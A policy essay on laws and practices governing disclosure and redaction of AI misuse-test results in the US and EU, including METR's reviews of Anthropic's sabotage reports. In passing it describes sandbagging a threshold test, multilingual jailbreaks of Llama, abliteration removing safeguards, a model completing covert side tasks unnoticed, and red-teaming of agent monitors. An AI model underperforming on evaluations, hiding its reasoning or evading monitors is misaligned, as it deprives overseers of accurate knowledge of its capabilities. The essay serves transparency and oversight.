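The White House declined to comment on Axios's report, and no official seems to have explained publicly why the framework is secret. There is a reasonable case for hiding at least some of the system, because the benchmark may include unpatched flaws or attack methods that the NSA itself uses. A rival government could also learn from the tasks what American experts find difficult. A columnist at Semafor argues that early access gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, an advantage it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks a secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and he suspects there isn't much to hide yet.

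Secrecy could also stop developers from training a model to look less capable on the test than it is. Suppose a model becomes covered when it completes 30 of 50 simulated attacks. A developer whose model completes 33 could train it to fail four of them and avoid the label, while leaving the model almost as useful to a hacker.

This is a good reason to hide the tasks from the public, but not the whole framework. The developers with the most to gain from gaming the threshold are the ones the White House invited to discuss the framework. The reviews are also voluntary, so a developer can avoid one by not submitting its model. Rival governments would learn very little from "30 of 50" without the tasks. OpenAI has already published a description of its own Critical level for cyber capabilities, so a threshold can at least be described without revealing the test.

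The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a coalition that wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The 28 signatories of *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) range from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accept that some portions may need to stay secret, but argue that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also say that Congress needs the text while it considers AI legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

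The argument about Congress is persuasive, because legislators can't sensibly write a testing process into law, or replace it, without knowing what it is. The argument about small developers depends on facts that are still secret. Some smaller companies attended the August meetings, and Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, said the reviews would cover only the top products of US developers. If so, most small developers wouldn't need a review, but one with a model near the threshold would still want to know where the threshold was.

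Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Withholding that interpretation is probably the hardest part of the secrecy to defend, because a legal opinion on whether officials may review models needn't describe any benchmark tasks or software flaws.

Senators asked for something similar in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, criticises the government's standards for judging a model's risk to national security as opaque. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, senators requested an unclassified reply about those standards, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework could take the same form, with public rules and the benchmark tasks in a classified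 annex. Trump's June order is a partial precedent, since its instructions for building the classified benchmark are public.

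## What must developers disclose by law, and what may they redact?

The June 2026 federal review is voluntary, but developers have binding duties in the European Union and California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. European officials can see much more than the public can, while American state officials mostly see what the public sees, plus some confidential filings on other matters. These laws all focus on very large harms, so a finding that a model can help someone plan an ordinary bombing may fall outside them.

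The US federal government briefly required some AI developers to report the results of misuse tests. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the government their red-team results. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, developers had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, and any on finding and exploiting software flaws. The list didn't include conventional explosives, and the public had no right to see the results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

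### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

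The Act has few details on how to do this, so the Commission had experts draft a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company promises if it signs the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary and isn't conclusive evidence that a company obeys the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies.

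Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it assesses risks and which risks it will accept. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, so the office should have the framework at least a week before release.

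Test results go into a separate model report, which the office normally receives by the day of release. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials therefore see actual prompts and answers, which GAO withheld from its readers. Five samples are too few to check a score, though the office can ask for more. If the company had graded a tenth of the answers wrongly, five random samples would miss every mistake about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

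A company may redact the office's copy of the model report only where national security law requires it. If an American developer's model did badly in a classified test, for example, the European regulator might not be allowed to learn the result.

The public is entitled to much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The company initially decides whether a summary is needed, and outsiders can't easily dispute that decision without seeing the report.

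The code also makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. As with Anthropic's comparisons between new and older models, a model that is safer overall could still be more dangerous in one subject. Without a summary, only the company and the AI Office would see the scores for that subject.

### How officials must protect what they receive

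*Article 78* of the AI Act, on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security, investigations, legal proceedings and classified information. An official who receives a working jailbreak therefore has to keep it confidential. But a bad score isn't a trade secret merely because it embarrasses the company.

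Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a criticism that the article favours companies. A regulator must show that information is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is a trade secret. This objection is serious where a regulator has to ask for each document, but weaker for companies that have signed the code, because they have already promised the AI Office an unredacted framework. It is stronger when anyone else wants the information, such as a researcher who asks the Commission for a copy.

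Anyone in the EU can make such a request under a 2001 regulation on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It can also refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests, but it must first consider whether the public interest in disclosure is greater. A request for a company's overall test scores might therefore succeed, but a request for its prompts would almost certainly fail.

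The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, and order a recall. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

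Information requests may be the most useful of these powers for misuse tests, because officials can ask about results that a company decided not to report. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may never hear of one unless it leads to a fine.

### What California requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The full text is in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

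A large developer must publish a framework on its website. It must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews its safeguards before release. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. thezvi has accused Anthropic of calling a revision a clarification. A rule like this helps with that problem, but only if the policy that changed is part of the framework the law requires.

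The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require sample sizes, comparison groups or margins of error, so a company could comply while leaving out most of the information specified in the STREAM standard.

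Large developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, such as a model evading the company's controls. But the law doesn't require developers to tell state officials more about the misuse tests behind a public release than they publish on their websites.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident reports and the internal-use filings are exempt from public records requests.

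### When is an omission a redaction?

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years.

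A useful notice could be short: "We removed two paragraphs on how our filter recognises requests for nerve agents, because they would help people evade it." Readers would learn what kind of material is missing and whether it was removed for security or business reasons. UK AISI's published policy doesn't give them this information.

Martinez writes in the *American University Business Law Review* that the right to redact covers only published documents, and that developers often use other companies' confidential information under nondisclosure agreements. The only trade secrets the law mentions are the developer's own, so a developer that wanted to redact an outside tester's private questions would need another ground, perhaps public safety or the trade secret laws that protect the tester. Preventing data contamination is not by itself a ground for redaction.

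These problems may seldom arise, because the release report only has to include summaries. A company that blacks out a paragraph must describe and justify the redaction, but if it writes a summary that never contained the paragraph, it has arguably redacted nothing and has no omission to explain.

OpenAI's system card for Astra probably satisfies SB 53, because the law requires OpenAI to publish summaries. If the law instead treated the card as a redacted copy of the internal Safeguards Report, OpenAI's general reason for withholding the full report might not be enough. California could close this gap by requiring developers to list the main topics they left out of a summary and the reason for each.

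SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers count as contracts and forbid a company from revealing a joint test result, the company might be able to leave that result out of its release report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is mostly a copy of California's law, including its thresholds, grounds for redaction and five-year rule. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

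The biggest difference is that New York can add to its rules without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could ask for a list of the topics missing from each summary. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

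In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois as the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Under the Act, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

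The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law that requires it to publish. That section also contains the redaction rules, so the auditor should consider whether each redaction was necessary, though it is unclear how well an auditor can judge this.

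State officials see less than the auditor. The company has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it sends that copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Both offices can request access to the report, but the company may still redact it. If an auditor wrote that a company had redacted a bad score for no good reason, the company might redact part of that criticism as a trade secret. Illinois could prevent this by giving the Attorney General the full report, which the law already exempts from freedom of information requests.

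| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to reduce risks | The framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
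| What government gets | Unredacted framework; model report with sample prompts and answers; incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Grounds for redaction | In public summaries, protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity; public safety; national security; other laws | Same as California | Same as California |
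| Who checks | The AI Office | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | A yearly outside auditor; the Attorney General can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The EU column describes companies that have signed the code, except for the penalty, which comes from the Act itself.

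For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter such a company from hiding a result that could delay a valuable product, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

The states will also be slow to report how their laws work in practice. California's first yearly reports on safety incidents and employee complaints are due on 1 January 2027. New York's reports start in 2028, and Illinois has until January 2029. Incident information will be anonymised and combined, and no state has to count redactions. A count for each ground, such as "14 for trade secrets, 3 for public safety", would show whether companies redact mainly for security.

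### An invented finding about explosives

Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model gives usable help with planning a bombing. Two bomb-disposal experts judge that the model's plan could kill 80 people in a railway station. Testers get the plan in 3 of 50 attempts, even with the safeguards on.

Under SB 53, the developer must first decide whether a model's advice to a human bomber is a "catastrophic risk". The harm is large enough, since the law requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the advice doesn't qualify, because the law also requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

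Small changes to the facts can reverse the answer:

| The model's part in the attack | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| It helps a person plan a bombing that could kill 80 people | No |
| It gives expert-level help with a bomb that spreads radioactive material and could seriously injure 80 people | Yes, unless much the same information is public elsewhere |
| It carries out the bombing as an agent, without meaningful human supervision | Yes |
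| It helps a person destroy $2 billion of grid equipment with rifles | No |
| It does the same damage in a cyberattack that no human supervises | Yes |

The company can therefore leave the bombing result out of its release report. It could even falsely claim that the model gave terrorists no useful help without violating SB 53, which forbids false statements only about catastrophic risk and the company's own framework. Other laws, such as those on false advertising, might still apply. If someone then used the model to carry out the bombing, the company wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same is true there.

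SB 53's list of weapons leaves out conventional explosives, which is hard to reconcile with the law's own threshold of 50 people. A truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, yet expert-level help with an identical attack wouldn't count. Instructions for conventional bombs have been available for decades, and legislators who wanted to avoid burdening developers could sensibly start with weapons that might kill thousands. But SB 53 already excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, so adding explosives to the list wouldn't force companies to report that their models can repeat such information.

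The European answer is less certain. The code (Samwald et al.) requires every signatory to assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Conventional explosives aren't on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security.

The company must then decide whether the risk is "systemic". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach or its effects on things like public safety, and can spread at scale. The company could argue that the risk isn't systemic because one bomb plot affects one railway station. A regulator could reply that a chatbot with millions of users would give all of them the same help.

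The answer probably depends on uplift, which is how much more the model helps than tools people already have. If an older model or a web search would help the bomber just as much, the risk is hardly specific to the most capable models. If novices using the new model produce viable plans three times as often as novices using a search engine, the case for treating the risk as systemic is much stronger. A European developer's duty to report a result like GAO's could therefore depend on this comparison, which GAO left out of its test.

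If the developer decides the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios for the risk, analyse it and include the results in the model report. The AI Office would see sample prompts and answers, and the public might get a sentence or two in a summary. If the developer decides the risk is not systemic, the office might not learn of the finding unless it asked. After an actual bombing, the developer would probably have to report the model's role, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes events in which an AI system indirectly leads to a death.

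Many smaller models escape all of these rules, whatever they help with. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which lost almost all its safeguards after abliteration, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is less than a hundredth of the American states' threshold and less than a tenth of the EU's.

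### Employees who report withheld dangers

Employees may be the people most likely to notice that a company has redacted a bad result without good reason. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Nor may it use a contract, such as a nondisclosure agreement, to stop them.

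The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suspected an improper redaction could go to the Attorney General, who could seek the unredacted text the company must keep.

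An employee who knew about the railway station finding would be in a weaker position. A conventional bombing isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and leaving the finding out of the report doesn't violate the law, so the employee could make neither kind of protected disclosure. California's general whistleblower law would help only if the company had broken some other rule. SB 53's new protections also don't cover employees who tell a journalist, or red teamers who aren't employees.

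Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But the law seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The legislature should correct this, since employees will be less willing to report if they fear that others could obtain their reports.

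New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law doesn't limit the danger to particular types of weapon, so an employee in New York might be better protected for reporting the bombing result than one in California.

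Samwald and colleagues leave the duties under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive intact, and the AI Act extends that directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The employee still needs reasonable grounds to believe the company has broken the law. For the railway station finding, that would again depend on whether the risk was systemic, which the employee might have to judge without seeing the company's full analysis.

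## How can outsiders check that a finding was withheld for good reason?

An employee may know why a company removed a finding, but outsiders can see at most that something is missing. A developer can give "security" as the reason for cutting either a working jailbreak or an embarrassing score, and readers can't tell from the document alone which one it cut.

Some checks are worth much more than others. A reader starts with some idea of the odds that an omission is justified, and new evidence should change those odds by a simple rule:

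new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the omission is justified ÷ chance of it if it isn't)

When an agency declines to comment, the reader learns almost nothing, because agencies are about as likely to decline when their reasons for withholding a finding are good as when they are bad. A check helps only if findings withheld without good reason would often fail it.

### The unpublished report of October 2024

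In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a government partner held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that they chose the red teamers from the 30 top scorers in an online contest with 457 participants. Two teams attacked products that four companies had submitted, looking for six kinds of harm from a NIST list of AI risks. The teams also had to judge whether the list was useful for this work.

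The teams found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an August 2025 WIRED article. For example, testers could get Meta's Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The participants wrote a report on their findings, but nobody published it.

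Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. They spoke anonymously, and it is unclear whether any of them took part in the decision. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. In a personal blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the report exists and never came out. To explain why, the participant gives only the date, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

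The political explanation is plausible but far from proven. A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden, so the change of president can't be the full explanation. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. That fits the July 2025 AI action plan, which called for NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk framework, but the plan also called for similar red-teaming. NIST may also have been slow to publish the report because it criticised the agency's work. Participants reportedly found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

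Security could justify withholding part of the report. In *Red Teaming 2*, the same participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, describes getting round safeguards with ordinary language. If people could find these methods without technical training, others could copy them without it too. This justifies removing the prompts, but not withholding the number of successes against each kind of safeguard or the criticism of NIST's categories.

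Later publications haven't settled the matter. Kennedy and colleagues' short paper, published a year later, describes the exercise's design but not the 139 methods or the results for each product, and refers to the organisers' "undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST did publish *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on a related pilot in which testers tried, for example, to get an AI application to reveal the endings of television programmes. NIST was evidently willing to publish red-teaming results on a harmless subject, which fits the security and political explanations equally well.

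### A reason for every omission

NIST could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing a dated notice: "We are withholding this report until the four companies have repaired their products." A stated reason is weak evidence at first, since anyone can write one, but it gives outsiders a claim they can later show to be false. If the companies had finished their repairs by March 2025, reporters could have asked why the report was still secret in August.

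METR, the nonprofit testing organisation, has compared Anthropic's public reports with the full versions, which gives some evidence of how accurate such reasons are. These reports concern sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model takes without being asked, rather than misuse. In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made five redactions and gave a reason for each in a footnote, citing "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one.

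METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the labels on Anthropic's five redactions mostly fair. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label on the fifth. Both labels were somewhat inaccurate, but neither hid anything scandalous. Even without METR's check, the labels show that Anthropic made most of its redactions to protect its business.

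Rules about redactions, including California's duty to justify them, don't cover facts that were never in the document. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR disclosed this in its review but said it hadn't examined whether Anthropic was right to leave each such piece of private information out of the report.

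### An outside reader of the full text

METR judges redactions by four criteria: their scope, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's is reasonable, and whether the missing text matters to METR's disagreements with the report. The last is probably the most useful to a reader, because a legitimate redaction can still remove the only good evidence for a claim.

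METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance, but that some removed important details about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these details should stay secret, and got Anthropic to add a summary of what it had removed, so readers of the public version know which part of the argument they have to take on trust. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR found that the redacted text had little effect on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside.

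A reviewer may learn more by asking questions than by reading the unredacted text. METR asked Anthropic whether training had pushed Opus 4 to change its written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. Restoring every redaction wouldn't have revealed the possible error, because Anthropic didn't know about it until it investigated.

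Reviewers still depend heavily on what the company tells them. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power.

METR reviewed both Anthropic's original report on Opus 4.6 and the version Anthropic revised in response to METR's comments. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the review of the original. The revisions had removed two significant issues and six minor ones. Publishing both reviews is a good habit because a developer that gets a bad review can fix the text before release and appear to have been careful all along.

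A review of a misuse finding could work the same way, but it would need different people. At least one reviewer would have to know whether a redacted passage about explosives would help a bomber, and METR's experience is mainly with what models do by themselves.

### Who can silence the reviewer?

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which checked both reviews before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the first. In the second, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the second review. METR disclosed this veto power and said it wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

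A veto can matter even if nobody uses it. Imagine a reviewer who objects to 80 percent of unjustified redactions and, by mistake, to 10 percent of justified ones. A reader who starts with even odds and then sees the reviewer approve can update to:

0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5 to 1 that the redaction is justified

Now suppose that the reviewer fears a veto and turns half of those objections into approvals. The reviewer now approves 95 percent of justified redactions and 60 percent of unjustified ones:

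0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6 to 1

The approval has lost most of its value, though the published review might look the same. METR published plenty of criticism, and there is no sign that it softened anything. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. That concession was valuable because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

METR got better terms for a later project on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any tester could add a similar sentence to the public version of a report.

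| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's funders | Anthropic, which gave METR access | Anthropic, including by veto |
| METR, on four developers | METR's funders | METR ran the project; each company chose to take part | The companies, but only for their non-public evidence |
| An auditor under the White House accord | Presumably the audited company | Each company, since the government appoints nobody | Presumably the company, unless the contract prevents it |
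| A legislator in a closed briefing | The public | Voters and committee leaders | Officials, where the material is classified |

METR probably depends much more on access from AI companies than on money. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, to pay for work including risk assessments. But it can't buy access, and a company that dislikes a review can choose another reviewer next time.

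Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy commits it only to work towards a practice of seeking public outside review of its risk reports, so future reviews are not guaranteed. After the August 2026 report came out, thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review but hadn't, and argued that it should next time. METR published reviews of two sections in October and November, but these covered misaligned models and automated research, not weapons.

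### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Outside readers usually first see a report when it is nearly finished, and the text may give no sign that a test was left out. An embedded evaluator may see the test before anyone decides whether to report it, and so could notice the omission.

METR has already done something similar on a small scale. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported that two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. These visits show that companies can tolerate hostile testing by outsiders in their offices and allow at least some public account of it.

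Being in the building isn't enough, though. Suppose a developer runs 40 misuse tests in a year and leaves two bad ones out of its reports. An evaluator who examines ten at random has only a 44 percent chance of picking either of the two:

1 − (30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.44

The evaluator could find both omissions in an afternoon by comparing a complete list of the tests with the reports. The most useful right for an embedded evaluator may therefore be access to a register where staff record each test before running it.

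Another drawback of the arrangement is that people who share an office with the safety team for a year will come to like them and may start to see the company's reasons as their own. Shorter postings would help, as would a contract that lets the evaluator's employer, not the developer, decide when a posting ends. The contract should also give the evaluator the right that Charnock and colleagues propose, to say publicly whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Without it, the evaluator may know that a finding is missing and be unable to tell anyone.

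### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the accord in September 2026 promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main terms. The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and reports to the board committee. None of the quoted terms requires a company to publish the auditor's report or name.

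An auditor could do this job perfectly without opening the system card, because testing whether a filter works doesn't involve checking whether the company described the filter's failures honestly. The first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so a company could also leave help with ordinary bombings out of the audit.

The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but they plan to meet regularly to set standards. Until they do, "passed its audit" could mean something different at each company. The unpublished federal framework might have supplied a shared standard, which is one more reason to release it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies have asked.

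Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". An unpublished audit can still make a product safer, because the board may act on the findings, but it can't give outsiders much confidence. A one-page public statement would be enough if it included the auditor's name, a list of the documents the auditor read, and a conclusion on whether any public claim about misuse testing was misleading. Illinois will require a public summary of the audits under its own law from 2028, so the companies will soon have to produce something similar anyway.

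### Briefings for legislators

In a closed briefing, legislators can hear details that would be dangerous to print, and unlike a hired reviewer, they don't need the company's goodwill. A briefing is also quick to arrange. But the people giving it choose what to include, and few politicians would notice a missing comparison group.

The public then has to rely on what the politicians say, which may settle little, as happened with Senator Warner's account of the classified Mythos test. A joint statement by senior members of both parties would be more convincing, since the two parties rarely have the same reason to mislead. It could be as short as "We have read the full findings, and the omitted parts concern unrepaired flaws."

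A congressional committee could also ask experts at the Government Accountability Office to read the unpublished NIST report and the emails about whether to release it, then say publicly whether security concerns explain the decision not to publish it. Outsiders would learn far more from this than from further anonymous interviews.

### Release after a fixed delay

Many reasons for withholding a finding stop applying over time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its system card had sample prompts and answers on subjects such as hate speech but few on weapons. Sarah Shoker, who worked on the weapons tests at OpenAI, said the company wanted to inform well-meaning readers "without informing bad actors" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, 2023). That was a good reason at the time, and it still justifies withholding any answer that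 would work as a recipe. But more than three years later, it is a poor reason to withhold how many weapons questions the testers asked and how often the model gave a useful answer.

If a report could be withheld for only two years unless a named person signed a reason to extend the limit, the NIST report from January 2025 would come out in January 2027. To extend the limit, an official would have to explain what danger remained, since most of the affected products have presumably changed a good deal by now. The case for withholding is stronger for Llama because people still have the old copies, but the press has already described the trick with languages.

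Delayed release doesn't help anyone who needed the information sooner, and the officials who made a bad decision may have left by the time it comes to light. But unlike the other remedies, it would let outsiders check a developer's record. After a few years, they could review 50 of its omissions and count how many were justified. If 48 were, they could reasonably trust the 51st. Readers currently have to guess the starting odds in the rule for updating odds, but they could base them on this record instead.

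### How much do companies disclose?

Two public scorecards compare companies' openness more broadly. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some of the indicators and companies between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive. The total score is also a poor guide to openness about misuse tests, because the indicators cover other subjects such as training data and computing power.

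The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies. According to the July 2025 edition, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. The highest overall grade was a C+. The institute's views may influence which questions it asks, but anyone can check whether a company has published a test.

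A company can improve its position in such rankings by publishing more, even if its tests are poor. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI examined whether developers' published biological tests measure the risk of someone making a weapon. A high score on a set of questions, even one reported in full, doesn't show whether an amateur could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think the difference between answering questions and doing that work is large.

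METR (2026) found a similar problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's objection concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, not redactions. Anthropic had relied partly on this survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.
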